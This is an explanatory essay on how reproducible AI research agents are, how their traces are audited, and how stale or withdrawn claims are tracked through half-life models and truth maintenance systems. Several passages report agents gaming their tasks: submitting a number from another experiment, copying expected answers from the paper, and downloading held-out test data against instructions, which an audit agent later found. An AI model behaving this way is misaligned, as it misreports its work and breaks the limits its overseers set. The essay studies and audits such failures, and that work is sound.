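A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually uses those probabilities to pick one at random. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software pick the most probable token every time. Without that setting or a saved random seed, two runs can diverge at any word, and one different word can lead an agent to open a different file or choose a different test.

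Even at zero temperature, rounding can change the output. In the number format most programs use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A company that hosts a model processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The same prompt may therefore get one answer at a busy time and another at a quiet one. Software can keep the order fixed, but the model then usually runs more slowly.

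The web changes too, as site owners edit and delete pages and search engines reorder their results. An agent that repeats a July search in December might find a paper that refutes its earlier claim. This is useful, but it doesn't reproduce the original search.

Hosted models are the hardest part to preserve, because the companies that run them can change or withdraw them. TheRouter's *Qwen3.7-Max Launches with Top Agent Benchmarks*, a vendor's guide, warns that quality can shift between runs if a program requests a model by a family name such as "qwen-max". Requesting a specific version helps until the company retires it. If a retired model had graded the answers behind C, nobody could repeat the grading, even with the code, data and checkpoint intact.

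Results can also depend on the harness around the model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the same 39 tasks with two harnesses. It scored 82.1% with each, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

A team can partly fix this by saving every model response and every web page the agent read. Anyone can then replay the run from the saved text instead of making live requests, and repeat the later analysis exactly, even after the model is gone. But if someone rewords a prompt, or fixes a bug that changes the next request, there is no saved response to use. Also, no one can tell from one saved response whether it was typical.

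Open weights, the downloadable numbers that make up a model, let people send new requests for as long as somebody keeps a copy, and let a team control how requests are batched. They don't preserve web pages, and they can't replace a closed model that did the original work. Grading C's answers again with an open model would test whether the result depends on the grader, but a different figure wouldn't prove the first one wrong.

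### How well agents reproduce published research

Agents are now very good at rerunning research when the authors have released working code and data. CORE-Bench tests this by giving an agent a paper's code and data, with few instructions, and requiring it to reproduce particular results. In 2024 the best agent solved 19% of the hardest tasks. By June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues reported that one agent had solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark and several others had solved 38.

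They made the corrections after reading the agents' logs and finding 15 faulty tasks and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as copying an answer from a file already in the package. Scores alone would not have revealed these problems. In one run on the corrected version, an agent found its input folder empty, searched the web for the paper's results, and submitted a number from a different experiment.

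Untidy materials make results harder to reproduce. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, averaged 93.4% over three runs, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 62.1%. Codex with the same model had solved 38 of the 39 CORE-Bench tasks. CORE-Bench takes its materials from a site where the code is known to run, whereas the social science archives often lacked software packages or used file paths that worked only on the author's computer. That may explain much of the gap between Codex's two scores, although the test conditions also differed.

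Alizadeh and colleagues included only results that were the same in three manual runs, except for ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Codex's score still ranged from 58.4% to 65.3% across its three runs, so the variation came from the agent.

Both agents recognised all ten impossible tasks when they had only the code and data. When they also had the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, apparently because they took the expected number from the paper. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the result suggests that a checking agent shouldn't see the answer, and this is easy to arrange. The Agent-Native Research Artifact, which raised reproduction success by seven points in its own test, already withholds the answer.

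Agents reproduce fewer papers when authors release less material. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The best agent in each group reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code. The groups contain different papers, so the missing files may not account for the whole difference. *RECLAIM* also ran each agent only once per paper and tested none of the strongest public models, so the rates are probably lower than agents could achieve in late 2026. Many of the failures look avoidable. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing limit, and in 63 of 400 runs the agent wrote out the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

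Agents seem to do better on PaperBench, where they must rebuild 20 machine learning papers from 2024 without the authors' code. The best score was 21% when the benchmark came out in 2025. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, listed scores of 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. These scores include partial credit for each step, so 93% doesn't mean that the agent fully reproduced 93% of the papers.

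*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), from UniPat AI, describes 93 reproduction tasks in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, earned 59% of the available credit on average but passed the 90% mark for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks. On 71 tasks, no agent passed that mark. The graders discarded each agent's outputs, ran its code from scratch with no internet connection, and gave credit only for the results of that run. Agents often built and ran the simulation but failed to show that the results supported the paper's claim.

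The largest attempt so far took place in July and August 2026, when volunteers set coding agents to work on papers from ICML, another leading conference. In Hugging Face's guide, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the organisers told agents to test each paper claim by claim and publish a logbook. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 2,226 papers were examined. An automated judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of them, and 266 papers were fully reproduced. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested, though missing files and small-scale tests make some of those verdicts doubtful. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, which is a good reason not to retire a claim just because one agent failed to reproduce it.

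Agents save people time. In a trial by Nadgir and colleagues, five of the researchers reproduced results from 20 papers, sometimes by hand and sometimes with an agent. Working by hand took 2.11 times as long as using the agent, which needed no help in 19 of its 25 sessions. The trial didn't establish whether the final answers were correct.

### Auditing the trace

An agent's own verdict is a poor guide to which of its results are right. In repeated tests by Nadgir and colleagues, agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and higher confidence didn't reliably indicate a correct answer. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) concludes that an agent's final message isn't enough evidence, and describes a workflow that stores the evidence separately and checks it there.

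In November 2026, Queen and colleagues tested whether a well-organised trace makes false claims easier to find. They compared three agents that had each built a program to classify variable stars: their own DiscoveryAgent, a research agent called Kosmos, and a general coding agent that they repeatedly prompted to continue. They took 50 claims from each agent's final report and made five test sets per agent, altering a different selection of 25 claims in each. The alterations included inflated figures, deleted caveats and invented validation steps.

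The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, used the same settings and tools each time. It read an agent's trace and labelled every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Queen and colleagues scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged claims that had been altered) and recall (the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged).

With DiscoveryAgent's trace, the auditor scored 0.965. It scored lower with the traces from Kosmos and the coding agent, and the scores of two smaller auditing models fell further on those traces. With only the reports, the auditor scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.667, so without a trace the auditor probably missed most of the altered claims.

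Its mistakes show why the evidence needs to be well organised. One altered claim raised the share of stars with data in a particular colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits of Kosmos caught it, because the relevant summary pointed to another file that held the true figure. Another altered claim, from the coding agent, left out a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion; the evidence was available but scattered across several experiments.

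Queen and colleagues were testing their own system, so an outside group should repeat the comparison. Each agent also supplied its own claims, and some sets were harder than others, although DiscoveryAgent still led after an adjustment for difficulty. A larger limitation is that every planted error contradicted the trace, so the experiment measured whether an auditor can check a report against its trace, which is easier than judging whether the science is sound.

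In a small trial, eight machine learning researchers had an hour to find 36 planted errors in a paper. The four who had an audit agent and the full trace found an average of 3.5 errors each, while the four who had only the paper and code found 0.25. But the second group wasn't allowed to use AI tools, so the trial doesn't show how much of the difference came from the trace and how much from having an AI assistant.

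The leak of test data in DiscoveryAgent's protein project is better evidence in one respect, because nobody planted it. The agent had downloaded the held-out data despite instructions not to, and an audit agent found the download by tracing where some stored predictions came from. After the team fixed this, audits found no further access. A bit-identical replay would not have revealed the leak, because the leaked data would have produced the same inflated score.

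### Computer-checked proofs

A proof written for a proof assistant such as Lean avoids most of these difficulties. Ding and colleagues describe proof assistants as sound and deterministic, meaning they accept only valid steps and give the same result every time. To check the proof, someone else needs the formal statement, the proof, and the right versions of Lean and its libraries. They don't need the agent's prompts, seeds or searches, and they don't have to trust the agent. Lean can also list the axioms a proof uses, which exposes extra assumptions and gaps the author filled with placeholders.

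A stranger has to trust the checker, and the one that Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents wrote for themselves was faulty. Lean is safer because it relies on a small core program that many people have examined, and separate programs can recheck its proofs.

No checker can confirm that the formal statement matches what the author meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a familiar-looking formula may mean something unexpected. A definition can also be so strict that nothing satisfies it, and then any claim about "every such object" is true only because there are no such objects. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, the formal statement has to require a smooth external force; otherwise Lean could accept a proof of an easier theorem. Anyone checking the statement therefore has to know the mathematics and Lean's conventions, and read every definition the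 statement depends on.

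## When does a conclusion go out of date?

A proof that Lean accepts today should still be valid in fifty years. Most of what research agents report won't last that long, because something changes after they record it. Errors are a different problem, because a claim based on faulty code was wrong from the start.

An expiry condition is a date or event that a claim's author names in advance to trigger a new check. An expired claim may well be true, but nobody should use it as current until someone has rechecked it. If the claim fails the check, the team retires it, meaning they mark it as no longer current but keep its record readable.

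### What makes a claim go out of date

A conclusion can go out of date because the world changes. Doctors used to recommend aspirin to prevent heart disease in people who had never had it, until newer trials suggested that it was more likely to harm them than help. Sensible Medicine's *Should evidence come with an expiration date?* attributes part of the change to patients in the newer trials having healthier habits and better-controlled risk factors than those in the older ones. The older trials may therefore have been right about the people they studied.

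A developer can also replace the system that researchers studied. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes an Oxford study that found AI often gave people wrong health advice. The participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and OpenAI has since moved ChatGPT to newer models. The finding still holds for the three models tested, but whether it applies to their successors depends on why the advice was bad. The main reason was how people asked their questions, and newer models may or may not handle those questions better.

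A conclusion can go out of date when a journal retracts a paper it relies on, when a larger study outweighs that paper, or when a test stops distinguishing between systems. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores on three generations of a reasoning test. Ten entries from June to November 2026 all score 98.5% on the oldest version but range from 89.2% to 95.8% on the second. Anyone who compared them on the oldest version alone would conclude that they were equally good.

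Tests become less reliable over time partly because their questions, or similar ones, get into training data. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although that numbering was not in the prompt.

| Cause | Event that could trigger a check | What a fixed date adds |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed | Often none, because the change is gradual | The main protection |
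| The system was replaced | The developer releases or withdraws a version | Catches it late |
| A source was withdrawn | The journal publishes a retraction | Catches it late |
| Stronger evidence arrived | A larger study appears | Catches it late, if the checker searches again |
| The measure stopped discriminating | Top scores bunch together, or the questions leak | Useful, because bunching can go unnoticed |

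Tying a claim's expiry to specific events is more precise than setting a date, but somebody has to think of the events beforehand and then watch for them. Setting a date doesn't require that foresight, so a date is a sensible fallback even for a claim with a long list of events.

### How long medical evidence lasts

Medicine has the best data on how quickly conclusions go out of date. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question and often combines their results into one estimate. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures from 1995 to 2005 and looked for signals that they needed updating. One kind of signal was a gain or loss of statistical significance, or a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect, on a main outcome or on deaths. New information about harm and caveats that would affect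 a doctor's decision also counted.

The median review went 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6) without a signal that it needed updating. But 23% had a signal within two years of publication, 15% had one within a year, and 7% were already out of date when they were published. Reviews of heart treatments went out of date sooner, as did reviews whose original studies disagreed. Subject specialists did not help judge whether a review needed updating, so some of these signals may have mattered little in practice.

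Shojania's appendix of criteria (2007) is a good model for writing expiry conditions. One kind of signal was a "pivotal" trial, defined as one that had at least three times as many participants as the largest earlier trial or appeared in one of five leading medical journals. Two people applying this rule would usually agree. The journal criterion would help little with research agents, whose work may never reach a journal, but the size criterion is easy to adapt.

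Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews, has tried expiry by date, with a policy of updating reviews every two years. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* questions whether that interval suits every review, because only 3% to 9% of updates changed the results and conclusions. The policy also didn't lead to many updates. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* counts 8,141 reviews of treatments and other interventions, of which 63.3% had no update. Some were presumably too new to need one, but the median wait among updated reviews was 57.3 months.

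Watching for events takes staff too. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* describes a programme that looked for new evidence and gave each review a priority for updating. The programme assessed 24 reviews between June 2011 and November 2012. It started with a backlog, and the evidence in one review was 62 months old by the time of the new search.

In a living systematic review, the reviewers keep searching for new studies, often every month, and add relevant ones as they appear. This takes enough work that they usually reserve it for questions that matter to a current decision, where the evidence is uncertain and new studies are likely. They can stop when any of these conditions no longer holds, for example when the answer is so well established that another trial is unlikely to change it.

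Reviewers can search for new studies often without rewriting the conclusion each time. They can decide in advance to leave a small study with a similar result for a later update, but to update immediately for a large study or a new harm. They also have to account for repeated testing, since checking for significance after every new study raises the chance of a false positive.

*Systematic online living evidence summaries* describes an update to a review of animal studies of nerve pain, in which a search three years after the original found 11,000 new publications to screen. It also cites an estimate that in fields with this much publishing, the median review stays up to date for just under three years. Research agents are an obvious choice for the screening, but they are also likely to increase the number of publications that need it.

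Writing in Sensible Medicine, Vinay Prasad and a co-author measured the age of the evidence directly, counting from the midpoint of each trial's enrolment period to August 2024. The median age was 24.1 years for statins, which lower cholesterol, and 8.6 years for SGLT-2 inhibitors, a newer class of drugs. The statin figure is shaky because 56% of the trials had no usable enrolment dates. The age of the evidence is a reason to look again, but it doesn't show that statins work less well than they used to. Age can also mislead, and they give the example of steroids for severe COVID, where the evidence is only about five years old but arguably outdated.

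### A half-life for claims

A simple model of ageing borrows the idea of a half-life from radioactive decay. If a claim has half-life h, the probability that it is still current at age t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

After one half-life, the probability that a claim still holds is 50%, and after two it is 25%. The model assumes a claim that has survived so far is as likely to fail next month as it was in its first month.

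Shojania's figures allow a rough test. The model column below uses a half-life of 5.5 years.

| Share of reviews out of date | Model | Observed, from publication | Observed, from the last search for studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0% | 7% | – |
| Within one year | 12% | 15% | 4% |
| Within two years | 22% | 23% | 11% |

The model closely matches the data at two years partly by chance. Seven of the 100 reviews were already out of date when the two-year period began, and about eight more went out of date in each of the next two years, which is slower than the model predicts.

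Measuring age from the last search makes the fit worse. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* reports a typical delay of about 14 months between search and publication in that period. Adding this to the half-life gives about 6.7 years, and the model then predicts 10% and 19%, still well above the observed 4% and 11%. Medical reviews seem less likely to go out of date at first, presumably because a trial big enough to overturn one takes years to run. This may not be true of AI research, since a new model can come out the day after an experiment ends.

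The age of a review's conclusion should still be counted from the date of the last search, because that is when the reviewers last looked for evidence. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* makes the same argument, but found the date in only 47% of abstracts. The age of an agent's claim should likewise be counted from its last search or run, even if the report comes out months later.

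The half-life also depends heavily on what counts as stale. If 9% of Cochrane reviews changed their conclusions after 57 months, the half-life would be about 35 years. This assumption combines the high end of one estimate with the median wait from another. Cochrane's reviews differ from Shojania's, so the two half-lives aren't strictly comparable, but much of the gap is probably because Shojania's counts signals worth looking at, while the Cochrane figure counts only changed conclusions.

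Most conclusions need more than one premise. If a conclusion needs m premises that fail independently, each with half-life h, the probability that all of them are still current is 2^(−t/h) multiplied by itself m times:

(2^(−t/h))^m = 2^(−mt/h) = 2^(−t/(h/m))

If a conclusion depends on m premises that fail independently, each with a half-life of h, its half-life is h/m. For example, four premises with half-lives of 8 months each give a conclusion a half-life of 2 months.

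This calculation underestimates how long a conclusion lasts if one event tends to invalidate several premises at once. A new model release might make all four stale on the same day, and if they always failed together, the conclusion would keep the full 8 months. The formula also doesn't apply to evidence that accumulates. The conclusion of a review that combines 13 trials can usually hold without one of them, and among the 100 medical reviews, those with more than 13 trials tended to last longer.

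### When is it worth checking again?

Let K be the cost of a check and L the loss from acting on a stale claim. Anyone who uses the claim at age t without checking it has an expected loss of (1 − S(t)) × L. Checking is worthwhile when this is greater than K:

1 − 2^(−t/h) > K/L, so t > −h × log₂(1 − K/L)

Suppose a claim about current AI models has a half-life of 8 months, and acting on it when it is stale costs 20 times as much as a check. Then K/L is 0.05, log₂(0.95) is about −0.074, and the check is due after 0.59 months, or about 18 days. At that point the claim still has a 95% chance of being current, but the 5% chance that it is stale makes the expected loss from acting on it equal to the cost of a check.

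| Loss ÷ cost of a check | Half-life of 8 months | Half-life of 5.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 5.5 years |
| 5 | 78 days | 1.8 years |
| 20 | 18 days | 4.9 months |
| 100 | 3.5 days | 29 days |

The rule applies when somebody wants to use the claim. A laboratory whose agents have recorded 100,000 claims doesn't have to recheck them all every 18 days, since most will never influence a decision.

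The 8-month half-life is a guess, and a good estimate would be hard to get. A team could count how many similar claims in its records had failed by a given age. But a claim that nobody has rechecked looks the same as one that has survived, so the team would tend to overestimate the half-life. The rule also assumes that a check always finds the problem. Some claims, such as the 83% rise in Florida's insurance premiums from 2013 to 2023, have no useful half-life.

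In AI research, claims fail in clusters when a developer releases a new model, rather than at a steady rate. The biggest weakness of a formula that uses only age is that it can't predict these releases.

### Eight months of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on unfamiliar games played on a grid of coloured cells, without telling them the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every game, while the most capable AI models scored below 1% as of March 2026.

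That held for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. It stopped being true around the start of June, when ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 1.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model, each from a different setup. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November.

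| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Frontier models | Below 1% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

An agent that recorded "frontier models score below 1%" in late March and checked every 18 days would have found the claim still true three times and false on the fourth check, in June. An agent that checked whenever ARC Prize posted a new score would have caught the change immediately. Either would have caught it months before a yearly review.

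The claim also depended on the setup from the beginning. The Decoder explains that the official test gave every model the same instructions and no custom software. With hand-built software, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the software's developers knew and 0% on one they didn't. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, without any change to the model itself.

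Around the time of the Opus 4.8 test, ARC Prize reworded its default prompt to invite models to carry notes forward. This change may account for a small part of the later gains.

Leaving out the setup makes it easy to compare results unfairly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without it. The fair comparison, without the adapter for either model, was 62.7% to 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

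The setup can also change which model comes first. On the standard setup, Faisal puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. In ARC Prize's table of best scores, GPT-6.2 leads 100% to 97.72%. Four entries from October and November score above 97% in that table, so the test is now little use for ranking them when each uses its preferred setup, though it still separates them on the standard one.

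It helps to split such a finding into two claims. The first is that the frontier models ARC Prize had tested on its standard setup by March 2026 scored below 1%. That claim is tied to a date, so it needs no expiry condition. The second, that AI systems can't yet learn unfamiliar games, is the one people would act on, and it should have expired when the next strong model came out.

### Expiry conditions for claim C

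The same split applies to claim C, the invented finding that method M lowers model X's sycophancy rate on benchmark B from 40% to 25%. That result describes one checkpoint and one version of B. People will want to use it more broadly, such as to decide how to train the current version of X, and that use needs expiry conditions. The thresholds below are invented.

| Check C again if | What may be out of date | What to do |
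|---|---|---|
| B's maintainers change its questions or answer key | 40% and 25% as current scores on B | Rescore the saved answers, or rerun the test if the questions changed |
| The developer releases a new version of X or withdraws the old one | The advice to train X with M | Test M on the new version |
| The journal retracts or corrects the cited paper | The use of B as a sign of sycophancy in ordinary conversation | Look for other evidence; the scores themselves still stand |
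| Somebody tests M on X with nine or more seeds, or a single new run falls outside 15–35% | The size of the fall | Analyse the old and new runs together |
| Untreated models from three developers score below 5% on B, or its questions appear in training data | B's ability to detect an improvement | Switch to a harder or unpublished test |
| Somebody wants to use C more than 18 days after the last check | Anything, including how people use X | Search for all of the above and for new evidence |

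The nine seeds follow Shojania's rule for pivotal trials, since C had three, and 15–35% is the expected range for a fourth run.

A check after 18 days should usually be a search that takes an agent a few minutes. Retraining X with M costs much more, so the rule gives it a longer interval. If acting on a stale C would cost only five times as much as a full rerun, the rerun is due after 78 days unless an event requires it sooner.

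Software can check for new versions of B and X and for a retraction notice. It is less reliable for the other conditions, because somebody has to decide whether a new experiment tests the same method. A program can also fail without anyone noticing, for example if the maintainers of B move their announcements to another page. The 18-day search limits how long such a failure can last.

When a condition for rechecking conclusion C is met, the team changes C's status from "current" to "check due". If C passes the check, the team records the date and the evidence it looked at, and counts the time to the next check from that date. If C fails, the team retires it and still has to find claim D and anything else that relied on C.

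## How does a withdrawn premise reach the conclusions that rest on it?

The withdrawal of a premise reaches the conclusions that rest on it only if their records name the premise and a person or program follows the links. In the 1970s, computer scientists worked out how a program can do this. In 2026, several groups adapted the idea to language-model agents, which rarely keep a complete list of what depends on what.

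### Storing the reasons for each belief

A truth maintenance system is a program that stores the reasons for each belief and updates the beliefs when somebody withdraws a reason. In *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester (1990) credits the idea to Jon Doyle, who set it out in his 1978 MIT master's thesis and published it the next year.

In Doyle's design, one program does the reasoning and the truth maintenance system records it. Each time the reasoning program draws a conclusion, it sends the system a justification, which lists the beliefs the conclusion rests on. The system labels a belief "in" if at least one of its justifications contains only beliefs that are in, and "out" otherwise. When a belief's label changes, the system rechecks the beliefs that depend on it.

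A justification can also rely on the absence of something. For example, a team could enter the rule "unless the journal has retracted the paper, treat a score on benchmark B as a sign of sycophancy in ordinary use". A retraction notice would then automatically withdraw that conclusion.

### Withdrawing the dataset behind claim C

In the invented example, claim C is that method M cuts model X's sycophancy rate on B from 40% to 25%. Claim D, which rests on C, is that M should be used on a larger model. Suppose the makers of the training dataset used for C discover that it contains questions from B and withdraw it.

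Suppose also that a second team had already trained X with M on a separately collected dataset and got 25% too. C then has two justifications, one for each dataset. D has one, which consists of C and the assumption that what works on X will work on a larger model. The system would proceed like this:

1. It marks dataset 1 as out, so the justification that uses dataset 1 fails.
2. It looks for another justification for C, finds the one that uses dataset 2, and leaves C in.
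3. It stops there, because C's label hasn't changed. D stays in as well.

Without the second team's work, the same withdrawal goes further:

1. Dataset 1 goes out, and C's only justification fails.
2. C goes out.
3. D's only justification includes C, so D goes out.
4. The system checks everything that rests on D, and continues until no more labels change.

The finding that X scored 40% before training stays in either way, because the training data played no part in it.

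When C survives, its label doesn't show that it has lost half its evidence, because the label can only be "in" or "out". Anyone who needs to know how strong C is should also look at its justifications.

### Labelling beliefs with their assumptions

De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, took a different approach. His system labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. If the checkpoint and the individual runs are left out for simplicity, the labels for C and D are:

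| Claim | Holds under either of these sets |
|---|---|
| C | {dataset 1, scoring code} or {dataset 2, scoring code} |
| D | {dataset 1, scoring code, M transfers to larger models} or {dataset 2, scoring code, M transfers to larger models} |

A user can see what follows from withdrawing dataset 1 by ignoring every set that contains it. Nothing needs relabelling, and the user can count those sets again if the dataset's makers fix the problem.

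The table also shows that every set includes the scoring code, a shared weakness that a count of justifications would miss. If that code counts refusals as honest answers, the second team's experiment can't support C either, because the two experiments are independent only in their data.

De Kleer's system can hold conflicting assumptions at once. One agent might assume that refusals count as honest and another that they don't. The system records the two assumptions as a "nogood" set and drops any conclusion that depends on both, but keeps those that depend on only one.

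However, the number of assumption sets can grow exponentially. If a conclusion needs ten premises, and each has two independent sources, there are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to support it. McAllester notes that simple relabelling takes time proportional to the size of the network, while de Kleer's method can take exponential time and memory, although it can be faster when there are few sets. A team with thousands of claims should probably compute assumption sets only for those behind a major decision and use simple relabelling for the rest.

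### Giving up a claim without denying it

A belief that goes out may still be true. De Kleer warns against confusing a lack of belief in something with belief in its negation. Alchourron, Gardenfors and Makinson build on that difference in *On the logic of theory change* (1985), where they distinguish contraction, which removes a proposition from a theory, from revision, which introduces one. Philosophers call their account AGM, after their surnames. A team that contracts its beliefs by C stops believing that M works on X. To conclude that M fails on X, the team would need a revision, supported by evidence such as new runs that show no drop in sycophancy.

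According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, contracting by a proposition p should leave a subset of the old beliefs that doesn't imply p, and should remove no more than necessary. That doesn't always settle which beliefs to remove. If a team believes that its dataset is sound, and that C is true if the dataset is sound, it has to drop one of those beliefs to give up C, but logic doesn't determine which. The AGM model finds the largest subsets of the old beliefs that don't imply C, selects the preferred ones, and keeps the beliefs they have in common. A withdrawal notice makes the choice easier because it identifies the premise that has to go.

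AGM's recovery postulate is a poor fit for research. It requires that removing a belief and then putting it back restores all the original beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it one of the most debated topics in the field. Suppose the team gives up C, along with its trust in the dataset, and a new experiment then shows that C is true. Under the recovery postulate, the team would have to trust the contaminated dataset again. A truth maintenance system avoids this because it records the new experiment as a reason to believe C, but not as a reason to trust the dataset.

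### How build tools and databases handle changes

Build tools such as Make use a similar mechanism. Make assembles a program from many source files, and when somebody edits one file, it rebuilds only the parts that depend on that file. Some newer tools also compare hashes, and if a rebuilt part is identical to the old one, they don't rebuild the parts that depend on it.

Databases do much the same with views, which are tables computed from other tables. A view might hold each method's average score, computed from a table of individual runs. If somebody deletes a run, the database can update just the average that used it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, treat this as the database counterpart of truth maintenance.

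Research claims are harder to update because nobody can recompute them all on demand. Rerunning C means training a model, and D is a judgement that no script can regenerate. A system for research agents therefore has to change a claim's status first and recheck the claim later. It can still borrow the shortcut from build tools and skip rechecking D if C passes its recheck with much the same result.

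### PACMI

PACMI (provenance-aware cascading memory invalidation) applies truth maintenance to an agent's memory, the notes that the agent saves and retrieves in later sessions. Each note is a node in a provenance graph with typed edges. A "supports" edge runs from a note to a conclusion it backs, and a "used by" edge runs from a note to something that relied on it, such as a decision. New evidence can add an "updates" or "contradicts" edge.

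Wang and colleagues replaced in and out with four validity states, because an agent has to rank its notes and not simply accept or reject them. The program scores each note mainly by its similarity to the question, then adds an adjustment for its state:

| State | How a note gets this state | Adjustment for questions about the present | Adjustment for questions about the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | No change has reached it | +0.12 | +0.04 |
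| Needs verification | A "supports" edge leads to it from an affected note | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Historical only | A "used by" edge leads to it from an affected note | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Superseded | New evidence replaces it directly | −0.22 | +0.12 |

The algorithm works as follows:

1. The program adds the new evidence to the graph and sets every note to active.
2. It picks up to six notes that the evidence might affect. A language model classifies how the evidence relates to each one, for example as a duplicate, an update, a contradiction or unrelated, and fixed rules correct some of its answers.
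3. The program marks the notes that the evidence directly updates as superseded. It leaves notes that depend on other notes for the next step.
4. It follows the edges outward from the superseded notes, one layer at a time, and assigns each note it reaches the state that goes with the edge. If several paths lead to the same note, the state furthest from active wins.
5. Notes it never reaches stay active. The program doesn't change the text of any note.

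When a question arrives, the program retrieves the five highest-scoring notes. A separate premise check then looks for outdated assumptions in the question. If it finds one, it adds the old and new facts to the instructions for the model that writes the answer.

If the dataset notice counted as an update, PACMI would mark dataset 1 as superseded, C as needing verification and D as historical only. The warning would reach D, but the algorithm is cruder than Doyle's method. It doesn't check for a second justification, so C and D would get the same states even if dataset 2 were intact. It also marks D as historical only before anyone has rechecked C, and has no step for restoring D if C passes.

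### What PACMI's test found

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases from five areas, including personal profiles, work projects and financial recommendations. Each case has six old notes and one new piece of evidence. The first note supports the second, which is used in the third. The other three should stay active, although one is worded much like the outdated note. Each case has three questions, for a total of 300. One is about the present, one is based on the false assumption that the old fact still holds, and one is about the past.

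| System | Wrong answers out of 300 |
|---|---|
| PACMI | 3 |
| PACMI without propagation along the edges | 11 |
| PACMI without the premise check | 50 |
| PACMI without preservation of old facts | 70 |
| Best rival, which links related notes | 29 |

PACMI's lead over the rival is statistically significant, and it comes entirely from questions with a false assumption, where PACMI got 97% right and the rival 71%. Most of this advantage seems to come from the premise check. Removing propagation raised errors from 3 to 11, but the increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Wang and colleagues explain that with only six old notes to choose from, the model nearly always received the new evidence anyway. Propagation might matter more in a memory of thousands of notes, but they haven't tested that.

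The biggest limitation is that the benchmark supplied the dependency edges. PACMI found every affected note, but the correct states followed automatically from those edges, so Wang and colleagues count this only as evidence that the program works as designed. The test also can't show whether PACMI invalidates too much, because every note downstream of a change was affected. The same model wrote and graded the answers, and each system ran only once.

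### Stopping a weak premise early

DeepRewind is meant to prevent an agent from relying on a weak claim. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (*DEEPREWIND*, 2026) added it to an existing agent that searches the web and writes reports. DeepRewind keeps a graph of the agent's sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, assumptions, plans, drafts and commitments (conclusions the agent has decided to build on).

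Before the agent commits to a conclusion, a language model predicts how the commitment would change the graph. The program scores three things from 0 to 1: how far the commitment would narrow the rival hypotheses, how much contrary evidence it would set aside, and how much work it would take to undo. It then calculates

risk = average of the three scores × (1 − chance that later research would expose a mistake)

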